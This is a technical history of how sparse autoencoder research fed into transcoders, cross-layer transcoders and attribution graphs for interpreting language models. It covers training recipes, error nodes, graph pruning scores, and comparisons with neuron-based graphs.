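Training a large sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute, so researchers wanted to use small runs to predict how many features to use and how long to train. The compute required is roughly proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. In April 2024, Anthropic varied both on a four-layer transformer and recorded the lowest loss for each amount of compute. Extrapolating the trend gives sensible settings for a run too large to repeat.

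For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\, C^{-0.084}$$

where $C$ is the autoencoder's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's own, and $L$ is the squared error relative to always guessing the average activation. According to this formula, ten times as much compute reduces the second term by about 18%, while the first never falls. Gao and colleagues suggested that part of the activation might be unstructured noise, which no dictionary can compress. They also found that larger language models need larger autoencoders to reach the same error.

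A lower loss does not guarantee better features. Gao and colleagues pointed out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could have a latent for every possible vector, which would let it reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per token but would explain nothing. Anthropic continued to inspect features by eye.

### Anthropic's recipe of January 2025

By January 2025, Anthropic had combined several of these ideas. For an input $x$ and a target $y$, its dictionaries compute

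$$z = W_e x + b_e, \qquad f = \text{JumpReLU}(z), \qquad \hat{y} = W_d f + b_d$$

and minimise

$$\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda_S \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\, f_i \lVert W_{d,i} \rVert\big) + \lambda_P \sum_i \text{ReLU}(\theta_i - z_i)\, \lVert W_{d,i} \rVert$$

The middle term is the tanh penalty that the group had abandoned eleven months earlier, now paired with a JumpReLU. This penalty multiplies each activation by the length of the feature's decoder column $W_{d,i}$. Without that factor, training could reduce the penalty by halving an activation and doubling the column, which would not change the output. Anthropic had introduced this weighting in April 2024 and considered it the most important improvement in that setup.

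The last term replaces ghost grads. Whenever a feature's response $z_i$ is below its threshold, the term pushes the response up, so every feature always gets a gradient. The term's coefficient is only about three millionths because it acts on nearly all features nearly all the time. Anthropic found the term extremely helpful against dead features.

The recipe also starts with far more active features than it aims to end with, and gradually reduces them. For a dictionary of $m$ features, the initial biases make each feature fire on a fraction $10{,}000/m$ of inputs, so about 10,000 features are active at once whatever the dictionary's size. The sparsity penalty then rises from zero over all of training, rather than just the first 5%. This fits the February explanation of why features die, since it gives each feature time to become useful before the penalty is strong. Anthropic cautioned that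 it had not tested every choice separately.

The recipe uses separate symbols, $x$ and $y$, for the input and the target because they can differ. The note describes autoencoders and crosscoders (dictionaries that cover several layers at once), but the formulas would fit a transcoder unchanged. However, the encoder starts as a scaled-down transpose of the decoder only when $x$ and $y$ are the same; otherwise, it starts with its own random weights.

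The earlier calculation shows why the transposed start has no obvious counterpart in a transcoder. If a feature reads direction $e$ and writes direction $d$, both of length one, adding it to an empty reconstruction changes the squared error by

$$-2\,(e^{\top}x)(d^{\top}y) + (e^{\top}x)^2$$

For a random $d$, the first term is as likely to be positive as negative, so on average a new feature makes the reconstruction worse. One of the most effective training techniques researchers found for autoencoders in 2024 was therefore specific to autoencoders. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* avoids the problem by starting the decoder at zero, so the untrained transcoder outputs only the layer's average.

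### What the cross-layer transcoder took over

The transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained uses JumpReLU and the tanh penalty, with the same weighting by decoder length. Its encoder's random starting range also matches the January rule for unequal inputs and targets. They thank Rajamanoharan, who also took part in the two-week sprint with Dunefsky and Nanda, for discussing how to implement JumpReLU autoencoders. Their description of the training mostly lists the details that differ from their earlier autoencoder work.

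They did not think these particular choices were essential. JumpReLU with tanh did modestly better than the alternatives on error and sparsity, but they suspected that other functions and penalties could do about as well. They set the learning rate and the number of training steps using rough rules from earlier experiments rather than precise scaling laws.

The methods for judging features came from the same line of work. Each feature has a page, often called a dashboard, showing text that activates it at various strengths and the output tokens it most promotes or suppresses. Ameisen and colleagues also computed two interpretability scores with a language model as the judge. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* uses a test of this kind, the sort eval, which Anthropic published in August 2024. It measures how well a judge can use examples of features' activity to tell the features apart.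 But in 2022 researchers were already reading the text that activates individual neurons, and OpenAI first applied its 2023 automatic explanations to neurons, so transcoder researchers could have adapted both methods without an autoencoder.

Other papers used OpenAI's methods instead. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trained a TopK transcoder for each MLP layer it studied in Llama 3.1 8B, with an auxiliary loss for any feature that had not fired in ten million tokens. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) still trained some of its transcoders with the main parts of Anthropic's January 2025 recipe.

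### When each fault came to light

Researchers found new problems with autoencoders while fixing old ones. In October 2024, Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark studied the "dark matter" of autoencoders, meaning the reconstruction error and any features that might be hidden in it. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose showed that autoencoders trained from different random starts disagree on most of their features, so an autoencoder's features are not a unique list of the concepts in a model. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested autoencoders on 113 classification tasks and found that they did no better than ordinary logistic regression. The first transcoder proposals came earlier, in December 2023 and January 2024.

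| Fault in autoencoders | When researchers reported it | Relative to the first transcoder proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Features spread over many neurons | October 2023 | Before |
| Dead latents | October 2023 | Before |
| Feature splitting | October 2023 | Before |
| Shrinkage | Early 2024 (known for L1 penalties since 1996) | After the December proposal, close to the January one |
| Absorption | September 2024 (unnamed examples in October 2023) | Mostly after |
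| "Dark matter" in the error | October 2024 (the error itself was known in 2023) | Mostly after |
| No unique set of features | 2025 | After |
| Weak performance on downstream tasks | 2025 | After |

The faults in the lower half of the table can't have prompted anyone to invent transcoders, but they could have encouraged Anthropic to build on transcoders in late 2024 and early 2025, when autoencoders' reputation was falling. Ameisen and colleagues list several of these faults, including shrinkage, absorption and the lack of a unique feature set. But they explain their preference for transcoders in circuit analysis with the familiar argument that autoencoders break down representations rather than computations. Most of the faults in the table are also poor reasons to switch to transcoders, since they come from sparse dictionaries in general, and several reappeared in transcoders.

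### Whether transcoders needed the new recipes

The older training method, with a plain L1 penalty, was good enough for small transcoders. Transcoders that Dunefsky and colleagues trained this way matched or beat autoencoders, and their advantage seemed to grow with model size. However, both kinds were trained at a learning rate chosen by testing transcoders, which may have favoured the transcoders. That choice also shows that researchers could tune a transcoder directly. One search over settings for GPT-2 small took about 200 training runs, which is practical when a run takes half an hour. The team did save effort by extending SAELens, a code library for training autoencoders.

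The autoencoders were also trained with the older L1 penalty, so this comparison shows that L1 did transcoders no more harm than autoencoders, but not how much either would have gained from the newer methods. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* used TopK for both, with no auxiliary loss for dead features, in dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents. In one of its tests, on Pythia-160M with 32 of 32,768 latents active, a language model given a written explanation of a feature judged 85% of examples correctly for the transcoder and 75% for the autoencoder. The plain transcoder raised Pythia's loss slightly more than the autoencoder did, by 1.23% against 1.10%, but adding a direct linear path from input to output reduced the increase to 0.73%.

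Published accounts differ on how widely later transcoders adopted the new activation functions. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) says that a set of transcoders for the Qwen 3 models, with 163,840 features per layer, used a plain ReLU, but *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* lists them as JumpReLU. If they did use a plain ReLU, the simplest function was still adequate for models of up to 14 billion parameters.

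The 2024 work probably helped with training at scale. About two-thirds of the features in Anthropic's 34-million-feature autoencoder were dead. The same share of dead features in a cross-layer transcoder would have wasted even more parameters, because each feature needs decoder weights for every later layer. Ameisen and colleagues could also draw on a year of experience with large dictionaries when choosing settings for training runs that were too expensive to repeat.

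Even at scale, though, the borrowed training recipes were not clearly the best ones for transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* counted the live features in transcoders of different widths on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. With about a million features and 64 active per token, a TopK transcoder had 895,000 live features under one training program and only 111,000 under another. In the second program, JumpReLU transcoders had about 262,000 live features whether they were half a million or a million features wide. The count covers only about 200,000 tokens, so it misses features that fire very rarely. But the two TopK results differ eightfold with the same activation function, so other training details must matter a great deal. The researchers suspect the starting weights, which get smaller as the transcoder gets wider in both the second program and Anthropic's January 2025 recipe.

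They also found a remedy that uses the layer a transcoder imitates. Each encoder row starts as the input direction of one of that layer's neurons, plus a little random noise, and the decoder starts at zero. Training then reaches the same loss sooner and leaves fewer dead features. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* reports that the special token at the start of each text makes transcoder training unstable and is better left out.

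Researchers could very probably have found most of the general fixes by working on transcoders. The calculation for shrinkage holds for any target, as does the explanation of how an L1 penalty kills a feature before it becomes useful. *Sparse MLP Distillation* had reported that heavier penalties left more neurons dead in what was in effect a transcoder, so the problem would have been obvious. Ghost grads and the auxiliary loss need only a residual error, which a transcoder also has. Even the false starts, such as the tanh penalty that looked promising but produced unreadable features, could have happened with either an autoencoder or a transcoder.

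In 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many independent researchers were all working on sparse autoencoders and correcting one another's methods within months. Few people were training transcoders, so a group that started with them would have had to do much of this work itself or persuade others to join. Anyone who wanted tens of millions of features needed this work, but little of it required the training target to be a copy of the input.

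## Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs, October 2024 to March 2025

Tracing transcoder features was harder in a commercial model than in GPT-2 small, because errors can add up over more layers and a graph with separate features at each layer quickly becomes too large to read. Anthropic's interpretability group spent the next six months on these problems and addressed them largely by combining existing techniques.

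### One dictionary for every layer

A feature that enters the residual stream at one layer often stays there for many more, so dictionaries trained separately on each layer will contain many of the same features. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, on all the layers together.

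They illustrated the problem with a hypothetical circuit. Features 1 and 2 are present from layer $L$ onwards, the MLP layers at $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them into feature 3, and all three last until layer $L+4$. Separate autoencoders would find five copies each of features 1 and 2 and three copies of feature 3, for a total of 13 features. Most of the connections between them would only show a feature causing its own copy in the next layer. An ideal crosscoder would have three features.

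Their other argument concerned superposition. Every layer adds its output to the same residual stream, so two neighbouring layers work almost like parallel branches, and a model could compute part of a feature in each. A dictionary trained on one layer would then capture only part of the feature.

The basic crosscoder computes one set of feature activations from all the layers and uses it to reconstruct each of them. If $x^l$ is the activation vector at layer $l$,

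$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l} W_e^{l}\, x^{l} + b_e\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{l} = W_d^{l} f + b_d^{l}$$

The loss sums the squared errors across all layers. It also penalises each activation in proportion to the summed lengths of that feature's decoder vectors, one per layer.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 autoencoders, one per layer. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, which suggests that many of the autoencoders' features were duplicates. With the same training compute, the autoencoders did better, by a factor of about two at large compute budgets, because every crosscoder feature needs weights for every layer. The crosscoder's clearest advantage was that it needed fewer active features to describe the whole model at once.

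Most crosscoder features were strongest at one layer and faded gradually on either side. Their directions often drifted from layer to layer, even where the features remained strong. Yun and colleagues had fitted one dictionary to all the layers of a transformer in 2021, but their method counted a feature as the same across layers only if it kept the same direction. A crosscoder can follow a feature whose direction changes, as long as it fires on the same text.

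In the note, Lindsey and colleagues identify duplication as the flaw in per-layer autoencoders but don't report any count of duplicates from before the crosscoder experiments. The 13 features are invented, and the comparison with 18 autoencoders tested the idea afterwards. Researchers could merge duplicates after training by grouping features that fire on the same text, but Lindsey and colleagues expected this to be difficult because autoencoder training is random, a remark that does seem to come from experience. They also mention that crosscoders had simplified the graphs in their own circuit work, so they had probably been looking at cluttered graphs for some time.

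A team drawing attribution graphs with only transcoders would have seen the same clutter, and so would have had a reason to combine the layers. In many models, the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer, so the model has to keep amplifying old information or new information will outweigh it. Transcoders trained separately at each layer therefore learn an amplifying feature at many of them. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that a graph built from such transcoders contained a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features.

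### From the crosscoder to the cross-layer transcoder

A crosscoder that reads from every layer is awkward for tracing a computation, because a feature can depend on layers later than the ones it helps to explain. Lindsey and colleagues therefore restricted where features could read and write. In one version, each feature reads from a single layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones. Another version, the cross-layer transcoder, predicts the MLP outputs of those layers instead. They had run only preliminary experiments with it, but were already considering using it for the MLP layers while holding the attention patterns fixed, and building a "replacement model" from interpretable parts.

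Ameisen and colleagues carried out much of this plan, and published it in March 2025. Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream that the MLP layer at $\ell$ reads, and $y^{\ell}$ the output of that layer. The cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, computes

$$f^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} f^{\ell'}$$

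Each feature has one encoder vector but a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer 10, for instance, is a sum of contributions from features that read at layers 1 to 10. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, f_i^{\ell}\big)$$

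where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ joined end to end.

Using the length of the joined vector lowers the penalty on a feature that writes to many layers. Suppose a feature has a decoder vector of length 1 at each of four layers. The crosscoder's penalty used the sum of the lengths, which is 4, but the joined vector has length $\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2$. Lindsey and colleagues had noted that using the joined length gives a better trade-off between error and the number of features active across the whole model.

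Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model, with 300,000 to 10 million features, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million. CLTs take more compute to train than ordinary per-layer transcoders (PLTs) because a PLT has one decoder vector per feature, while a CLT has about half as many per feature as the model has layers. The researchers estimated that a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, would take about 210 hours to train on one H100, a high-end GPU. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and more data, they estimated about 3,800 hours. With the same training compute, CLTs did better than PLTs on some measures and about equally well on others.

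Training a CLT raises some problems that a single-layer autoencoder doesn't have, such as how to divide the active features among layers. *Cross-Layer TopK*, from November 2026, studied this on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. When every layer had ten active features per token, the transcoder left more than 40% of the variance unexplained in the outputs of layers 15 to 19, but less than 4% in the last layer. Another version chose the 360 strongest features per token across all layers, and its average error was slightly lower. It gave layer 16 about 14 features on average and the last layer fewer than one. Early layers received more than their own outputs seemed to require, probably because their features can also help reconstruct the outputs of later layers. The JumpReLU recipe that Anthropic had carried over from autoencoders did worst of the methods tested, and 41% of its features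 were dead, compared with about 3% for the alternatives.

### Error nodes

The simplest use of a CLT is to run the replacement model, in which the CLT replaces the MLP layers. The attention layers work as usual, but each encoder receives a residual stream changed by errors from earlier layers, which never happened during training.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement model on tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest tokens. With the largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely token matched the original's in about 50% of cases. Per-layer transcoders did worse. Matching half the time is impressive for a model with no MLP layers of its own, but a replacement model that gives a different answer is not much help in explaining why the original gave the answer it did.

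The remedy came from work on autoencoders. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained them on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at each layer of Pythia-70M, the small six-layer model. The autoencoders missed between 1% and 15% of the variance in their inputs. As *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* explains, the errors accumulate when many autoencoders run inside a model together, and all but destroy its performance. Marks and colleagues avoided this by keeping the missing part:

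$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and the error $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part of the activation that the features don't reproduce. The error has its own node in the graph. The features and the error together equal the original activation exactly, so the model's behavior is unchanged.

To find the nodes that mattered, they compared pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". A measure $m$ recorded how strongly the model preferred "are" to "is". The effect of a node $a$ is the change in $m$ when $a$ takes its value from the second prompt while everything before it comes from the first. Measuring this separately for every feature would take too many runs, so they estimated it from the gradient:

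$$\text{effect of } a \approx \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{second}} - a_{\text{first}})$$

This shortcut was already in use for neurons and attention heads. It underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so in their main experiments Marks and colleagues took gradients at ten points between the two values.

On grammatical agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas a graph of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. This comparison gives the autoencoders an advantage, because one error node can carry a whole vector of unexplained information. Performance fell sharply when the researchers removed the error nodes for the residual stream, and less when they removed those for the MLP and attention outputs. They also used a circuit to improve a classifier that was supposed to predict people's professions but relied on gender. A person picked out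 the irrelevant features, and switching them off raised the classifier's accuracy on balanced data from 62% to 88.5%.

Useful graphs of sparse features for particular behaviours therefore existed a year before *Circuit Tracing*, without any transcoders. Transcoders made it possible to calculate the connections exactly, whereas Marks and colleagues had to estimate them.

Error nodes also weaken the incentive to improve the dictionary, because they add back whatever it misses. The reconstruction then matches the model exactly even when the dictionary is poor, whereas the mismatch would be obvious without error nodes. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* argues that such black-box nodes defeat the purpose of looking for interpretable circuits. The objection applies equally to graphs built from transcoders.

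### The local replacement model and its edges

For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model by adding the CLT's error on that prompt back to the replacement model at every layer and token position. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors constant at the values recorded from the original model, as the 2021 framework did with attention. The local model matches the original's activations and output exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

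Only the features themselves are still nonlinear. A researcher can therefore treat the whole model as one large network, with features in place of neurons, and calculate its connections from the weights. The graph has four kinds of nodes: input tokens, active features, errors and possible output tokens. Errors have no incoming edges because nothing in the graph explains them.

An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ extends the single-layer formula of Dunefsky and colleagues to features that write in several places:

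$$A_{s \to t} = f_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(d_s^{\,\ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell}\; e_t$$

Here $f_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction that the later feature reads. The sum covers every layer the earlier feature writes to before the later one reads. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ adds up all the routes from the earlier feature's output at layer $\ell$ to the later feature's input through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, including routes that pass through several heads in turn.

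The edges into a feature add up to its value before the JumpReLU. Because everything outside the features is linear, a single backward pass from a feature gives the exact strength of every edge into it. In presenting *circuit-tracer*, an open-source implementation, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) contrast these exact strengths with the gradient estimates of Marks and colleagues, which are fast but less accurate.

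In one example, the 18-layer model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that promote the matching letter in the right position. These lead to a feature for saying "DAG" and then to the output. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the method can't show.

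Attribution graphs sometimes leave out the most important step. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally" because an attention head attends to the token that followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph shows only that "Sally" in the input led to "Sally" in the output. Researchers had explained this behaviour in attention-only models years before, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method is in a sense a step backwards in this case. The omission comes from freezing attention, so better dictionaries for the MLP layers wouldn't fix it.

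Transcoders were also supposed to provide connections between features that hold for every prompt, which had been the main argument of Dunefsky and colleagues. These fixed connections proved hard to use because millions of features share one stream, so almost every pair has a connection, including pairs that never fire together. In a sample of 1,000 features, even many of the strongest positive connections joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Weighting the connections by how often both features fire made many more of them interpretable, but the results then depended heavily on those statistics. The fixed connections worked well in the narrow area of two-digit addition, but Ameisen and colleagues mostly studied one prompt at a time.

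### Pruning and scoring a graph

About a hundred or more features are active at each token position, so a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues measure how much each one influences the output, either directly or through other nodes. They replace every edge weight with its absolute value, then scale the edges into each node so that they add up to one. If $A$ is the resulting table of direct influence, $A^2$ gives the influence along paths with two links, $A^3$ along paths with three, and so on. The total is

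$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

A small graph shows how this works. It has one input token, one feature and one output. The output draws 0.6 of its influence from the feature and 0.4 from an error node. The feature draws 0.75 from the input and the remaining 0.25 from a second error node. The influence on the output along each complete path is then

| Path | Influence |
|---|---|
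| Input → feature → output | 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 |
| Second error → feature → output | 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 |
| First error → output | 0.40 |

The replacement score is the share of influence that runs all the way from the input to the output through features, which is 0.45 here. The completeness score looks at one link at a time. For each node, it takes the fraction of incoming influence that doesn't come from errors, and averages these fractions, weighted by how much each node matters to the output. The output has weight 1 and the feature has weight 0.6, so

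$$\text{completeness} = \frac{1 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.75}{1 + 0.6} = \frac{1.05}{1.6} \approx 0.66$$

The completeness score gives partial credit to a path that starts at an error node but continues through features, while the replacement score gives it none. Both scores fall when errors carry more of the influence, which restores some of the incentive that error nodes remove.

Pruning uses the same numbers. The feature has an influence of 0.6, the input 0.45, and the two errors 0.4 and 0.15, for a total of 1.6. By default, researchers keep the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the total, so here they would drop only the smaller error. They then prune edges the same way, with a threshold of 98%. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses the same two thresholds but considers only the 7,500 most influential features, to save memory.

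On real prompts, pruning typically removes about nine in ten nodes and leaves one edge in 500. Influence from pruned nodes counts as error when the scores are recalculated, so pruning a graph further lowers its scores. For one acronym prompt, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes (the default threshold), and 0.58 with 27 nodes. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose the thresholds by hand and call the choice arbitrary.

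The absolute values are a weak point, because an edge that suppresses a feature counts the same as one that excites it. The graph also leaves out features that are inactive because something suppressed them, even when their inactivity is the reason for the model's answer.

### What the cross-layer design added

Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs from a CLT and from PLTs with the same total number of features, 10 million, on the 18-layer model. They give exact figures for single prompts:

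| Measure | CLT | PLTs | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length, input to output | 2.3 | 3.7 | An analogy about capital cities |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 | A patent-office sentence ending in "telephone" |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 | The same sentence |

Averages over 260 prompts support the result from the single prompt, which is weak evidence on its own. Moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other change of method, while adding more features produced smaller and smaller improvements.

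The two scores differ in how much they favour the CLT, and path length probably explains why. If a fraction $c$ of the influence at each link comes from something other than an error, a path with $k$ links keeps roughly $c^k$. Using the figures in the table,

$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60 \qquad\qquad 0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$$

These are close to the actual replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. The match is partly luck, since the path lengths come from another prompt, but it suggests that the CLT explained each link only slightly better than the PLTs did. The CLT's main advantage was that its paths had fewer links on which to lose influence.

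Shorter paths are also easier to read, and a missing feature is less likely to break them. But if the model amplifies a feature layer by layer, a graph that shows this as one step describes a different mechanism. The October note had identified this risk.

Outside Anthropic, Hanna and colleagues released per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for several open models and found both usable. With a CLT for Gemma 2 2B, they traced how the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and found features for Texas on the path from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed these and strongly activated features for California, the most likely answer changed to Sacramento. With existing PLTs for the same model, they found separate features for basketball and for Spanish in a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan. Switching off the Spanish features made the model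 continue in English. So the cross-layer design made graphs simpler, but researchers could find such circuits without it.

### Grouping features and testing the result

A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes, many of which do nearly the same thing. In the acronym example, three features fire on "Digital", each for a different spelling or context, but only the word's initial D matters for the answer. Ameisen and colleagues group such features by hand into "supernodes", and the simplified diagrams in their paper show only these.

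Marks and colleagues had done something very similar. For subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", they labelled each feature in a circuit of 86 nodes and grouped them by function. One group detected whether the subject was singular or plural, another detected the start of the clause, and another promoted the matching verb form.

Grouping by hand takes a lot of work and involves judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) later tried to automate the step by keeping the features responsible for 95% of the influence and grouping them by how they respond to other prompts. It evaluates the result with versions of the two scores that count only grouped features.

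Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing features in the original model. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had one path for the approximate size of the answer and another for its last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the other mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. Suppressing the features for 9 gave 91. The second result doesn't fit the explanation that the model added the remaining digit to itself, which would give 98 in the first case but 92 in the second.

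Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. This is fairly strong support, but the tests held attention fixed, so they couldn't reveal effects that act through it. Direct connections are also almost certain to pass the test, because the experiment adds the same vector that the researchers used to calculate the edge. The informative cases are those in which the change has to travel through intermediate features, and agreement worsens over many layers.

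### Graphs made from neurons

The graph method does not require the nodes to come from a dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues state that researchers could use per-layer transcoders or even the model's own MLP neurons as nodes, keep all the later steps, and still learn useful things. They expect graphs of raw neurons to produce "plenty of interesting insights".

*Circuit Tracing* compared transcoders with neurons, which it made sparse by setting every activation below a threshold to zero. Cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer transcoders on all its measures of interpretability, sparsity and error, and both did substantially better than neurons at every threshold tested. For its attribution graphs, the paper used a threshold at which the neurons were about as interpretable as the features of its smallest dictionaries.

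Later work has made this result look less decisive. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* repeated the comparison on Gemma 3 4B and at first found the same thing. With only the strongest neurons left on, the layer's output was further from the original than a constant average, and the model's predictions changed a great deal. The researchers then trained a single matrix to correct the output of the remaining neurons. This kept the predictions closer to the original model's than transcoders did, although the layer's output still had a larger error than the transcoders' output. This suggests that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the model's predictions.

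With 10 to 100 active units per token, neuron graphs had lower replacement scores than graphs from Google's published transcoders, but not lower than those from TopK transcoders. The researchers still found recognisable features in a neuron graph, including some for distress.

If neurons are adequate nodes, attribution graphs depended less on sparse dictionaries of any kind than the 2025 comparison implies. But that comparison gave Anthropic a good reason to prefer transcoders at the time, since nobody there had tried the correction.

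### Where each part came from

Error nodes are the part of the method that most clearly originated in a failure of autoencoders. Marks and colleagues needed them because their autoencoders lost information. Transcoders lose information too, and a researcher who had seen what happened to GPT-2 small when all its MLP layers were replaced would have had the same reason to track the loss. Ameisen and colleagues list error nodes among their differences from earlier transcoder graphs, although both Dunefsky and colleagues and Ge and colleagues had already included them in their graphs.

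The measure of indirect influence was new, but earlier transcoder graphs had simpler ways of pruning. Dunefsky and colleagues kept the largest contributions at each step, which can discard a node whose importance appears only in later steps. The new measure avoids this by calculating influence over the whole graph.

| Design choice | Earlier source | Part played by autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging the MLP layer with a transcoder | Dunefsky and colleagues, after two short proposals | Their features lie on either side of the neurons, which is visible without training one |
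| Decoders that write to all later layers | Lindsey and colleagues; Yun and colleagues for a dictionary shared by all layers | Duplicate features gave the stated reason, but per-layer transcoders have them too |
| Error nodes | Marks and colleagues | A direct response to their reconstruction error |
| Frozen attention | Elhage and colleagues | None; it dates from 2021 |
| Pruning by influence on the output | Simpler versions in Dunefsky and colleagues and Ge and colleagues | Marks and colleagues also filtered nodes by their effects, with a method already used on neurons |
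| Features grouped by hand | Marks and colleagues | First done with their features, but transcoders also produce many similar ones |

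## Which autoencoder failures returned in transcoders, 2025 to 2026

By 2025, enough groups had trained transcoders that researchers could check them for faults already found in autoencoders. The results give another test of how much the experience with autoencoders mattered. If people moved to transcoders because they had learned how to avoid a particular fault, transcoders should have less of it. The move can't have depended on solving a fault that came back unchanged, although that fault may still have made people more willing to try something else.

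### Connections between features

Transcoders largely solved the problem of connecting features across an MLP layer, and groups outside Anthropic soon found the same on other models. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues pooled replications from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. In Gemma 2 2B, the graph for the Dallas prompt had direct paths from Dallas to Austin as well as the one through Texas. In Llama 3.2 1B, the graphs included features that mark the end of a clause or the subject of a sentence. The model uses them on fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" could end this clause or start the next. Changing these features changed how the model continued the sentence.

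These connections are exact only inside the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to features in the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew in later layers. Larger dictionaries made the directions slightly less accurate and the sizes of the effects much less accurate. A single link is therefore fairly reliable, but a long chain is much less so.

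It is harder to establish whether transcoder features are the units that the layer actually uses. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) set up a test with a known answer. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, and allowed only the eight strongest in each layer to fire on any token. Each MLP layer in this model is therefore the kind of wide, sparse network that ordinary layers may be approximating. Its neurons are also easy to interpret: given a written description of each neuron, a language model judged 87% of examples correctly, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

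They then trained a transcoder and an autoencoder to reproduce the output of one middle layer, and gave each the layer's true width and sparsity. For each real neuron, they found the learned feature with the most similar output direction.

| Measure | Transcoder | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity to the real neurons | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.010 | 0.038 |

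The transcoder also did better at other sparsity levels and with newer ways of enforcing sparsity. But the test favours it, because the layer has the same form as a transcoder. A transcoder could in principle copy the layer exactly, while an autoencoder has to infer the neurons from their combined output. Even with this advantage and an error of just 1%, the transcoder's features were often only roughly aligned with the real neurons, so a low error is weak evidence that a transcoder has found the right units.

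The most closely matched comparison used the image generator FLUX.1, which keeps separate streams for the picture and the text prompt. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained three transcoders and three autoencoders for each stream at three depths, changing only the training objective. In all six settings, the transcoders were about as accurate as the autoencoders at the same sparsity, or slightly more accurate. The transcoders' main advantage was again that researchers could trace connections through them.

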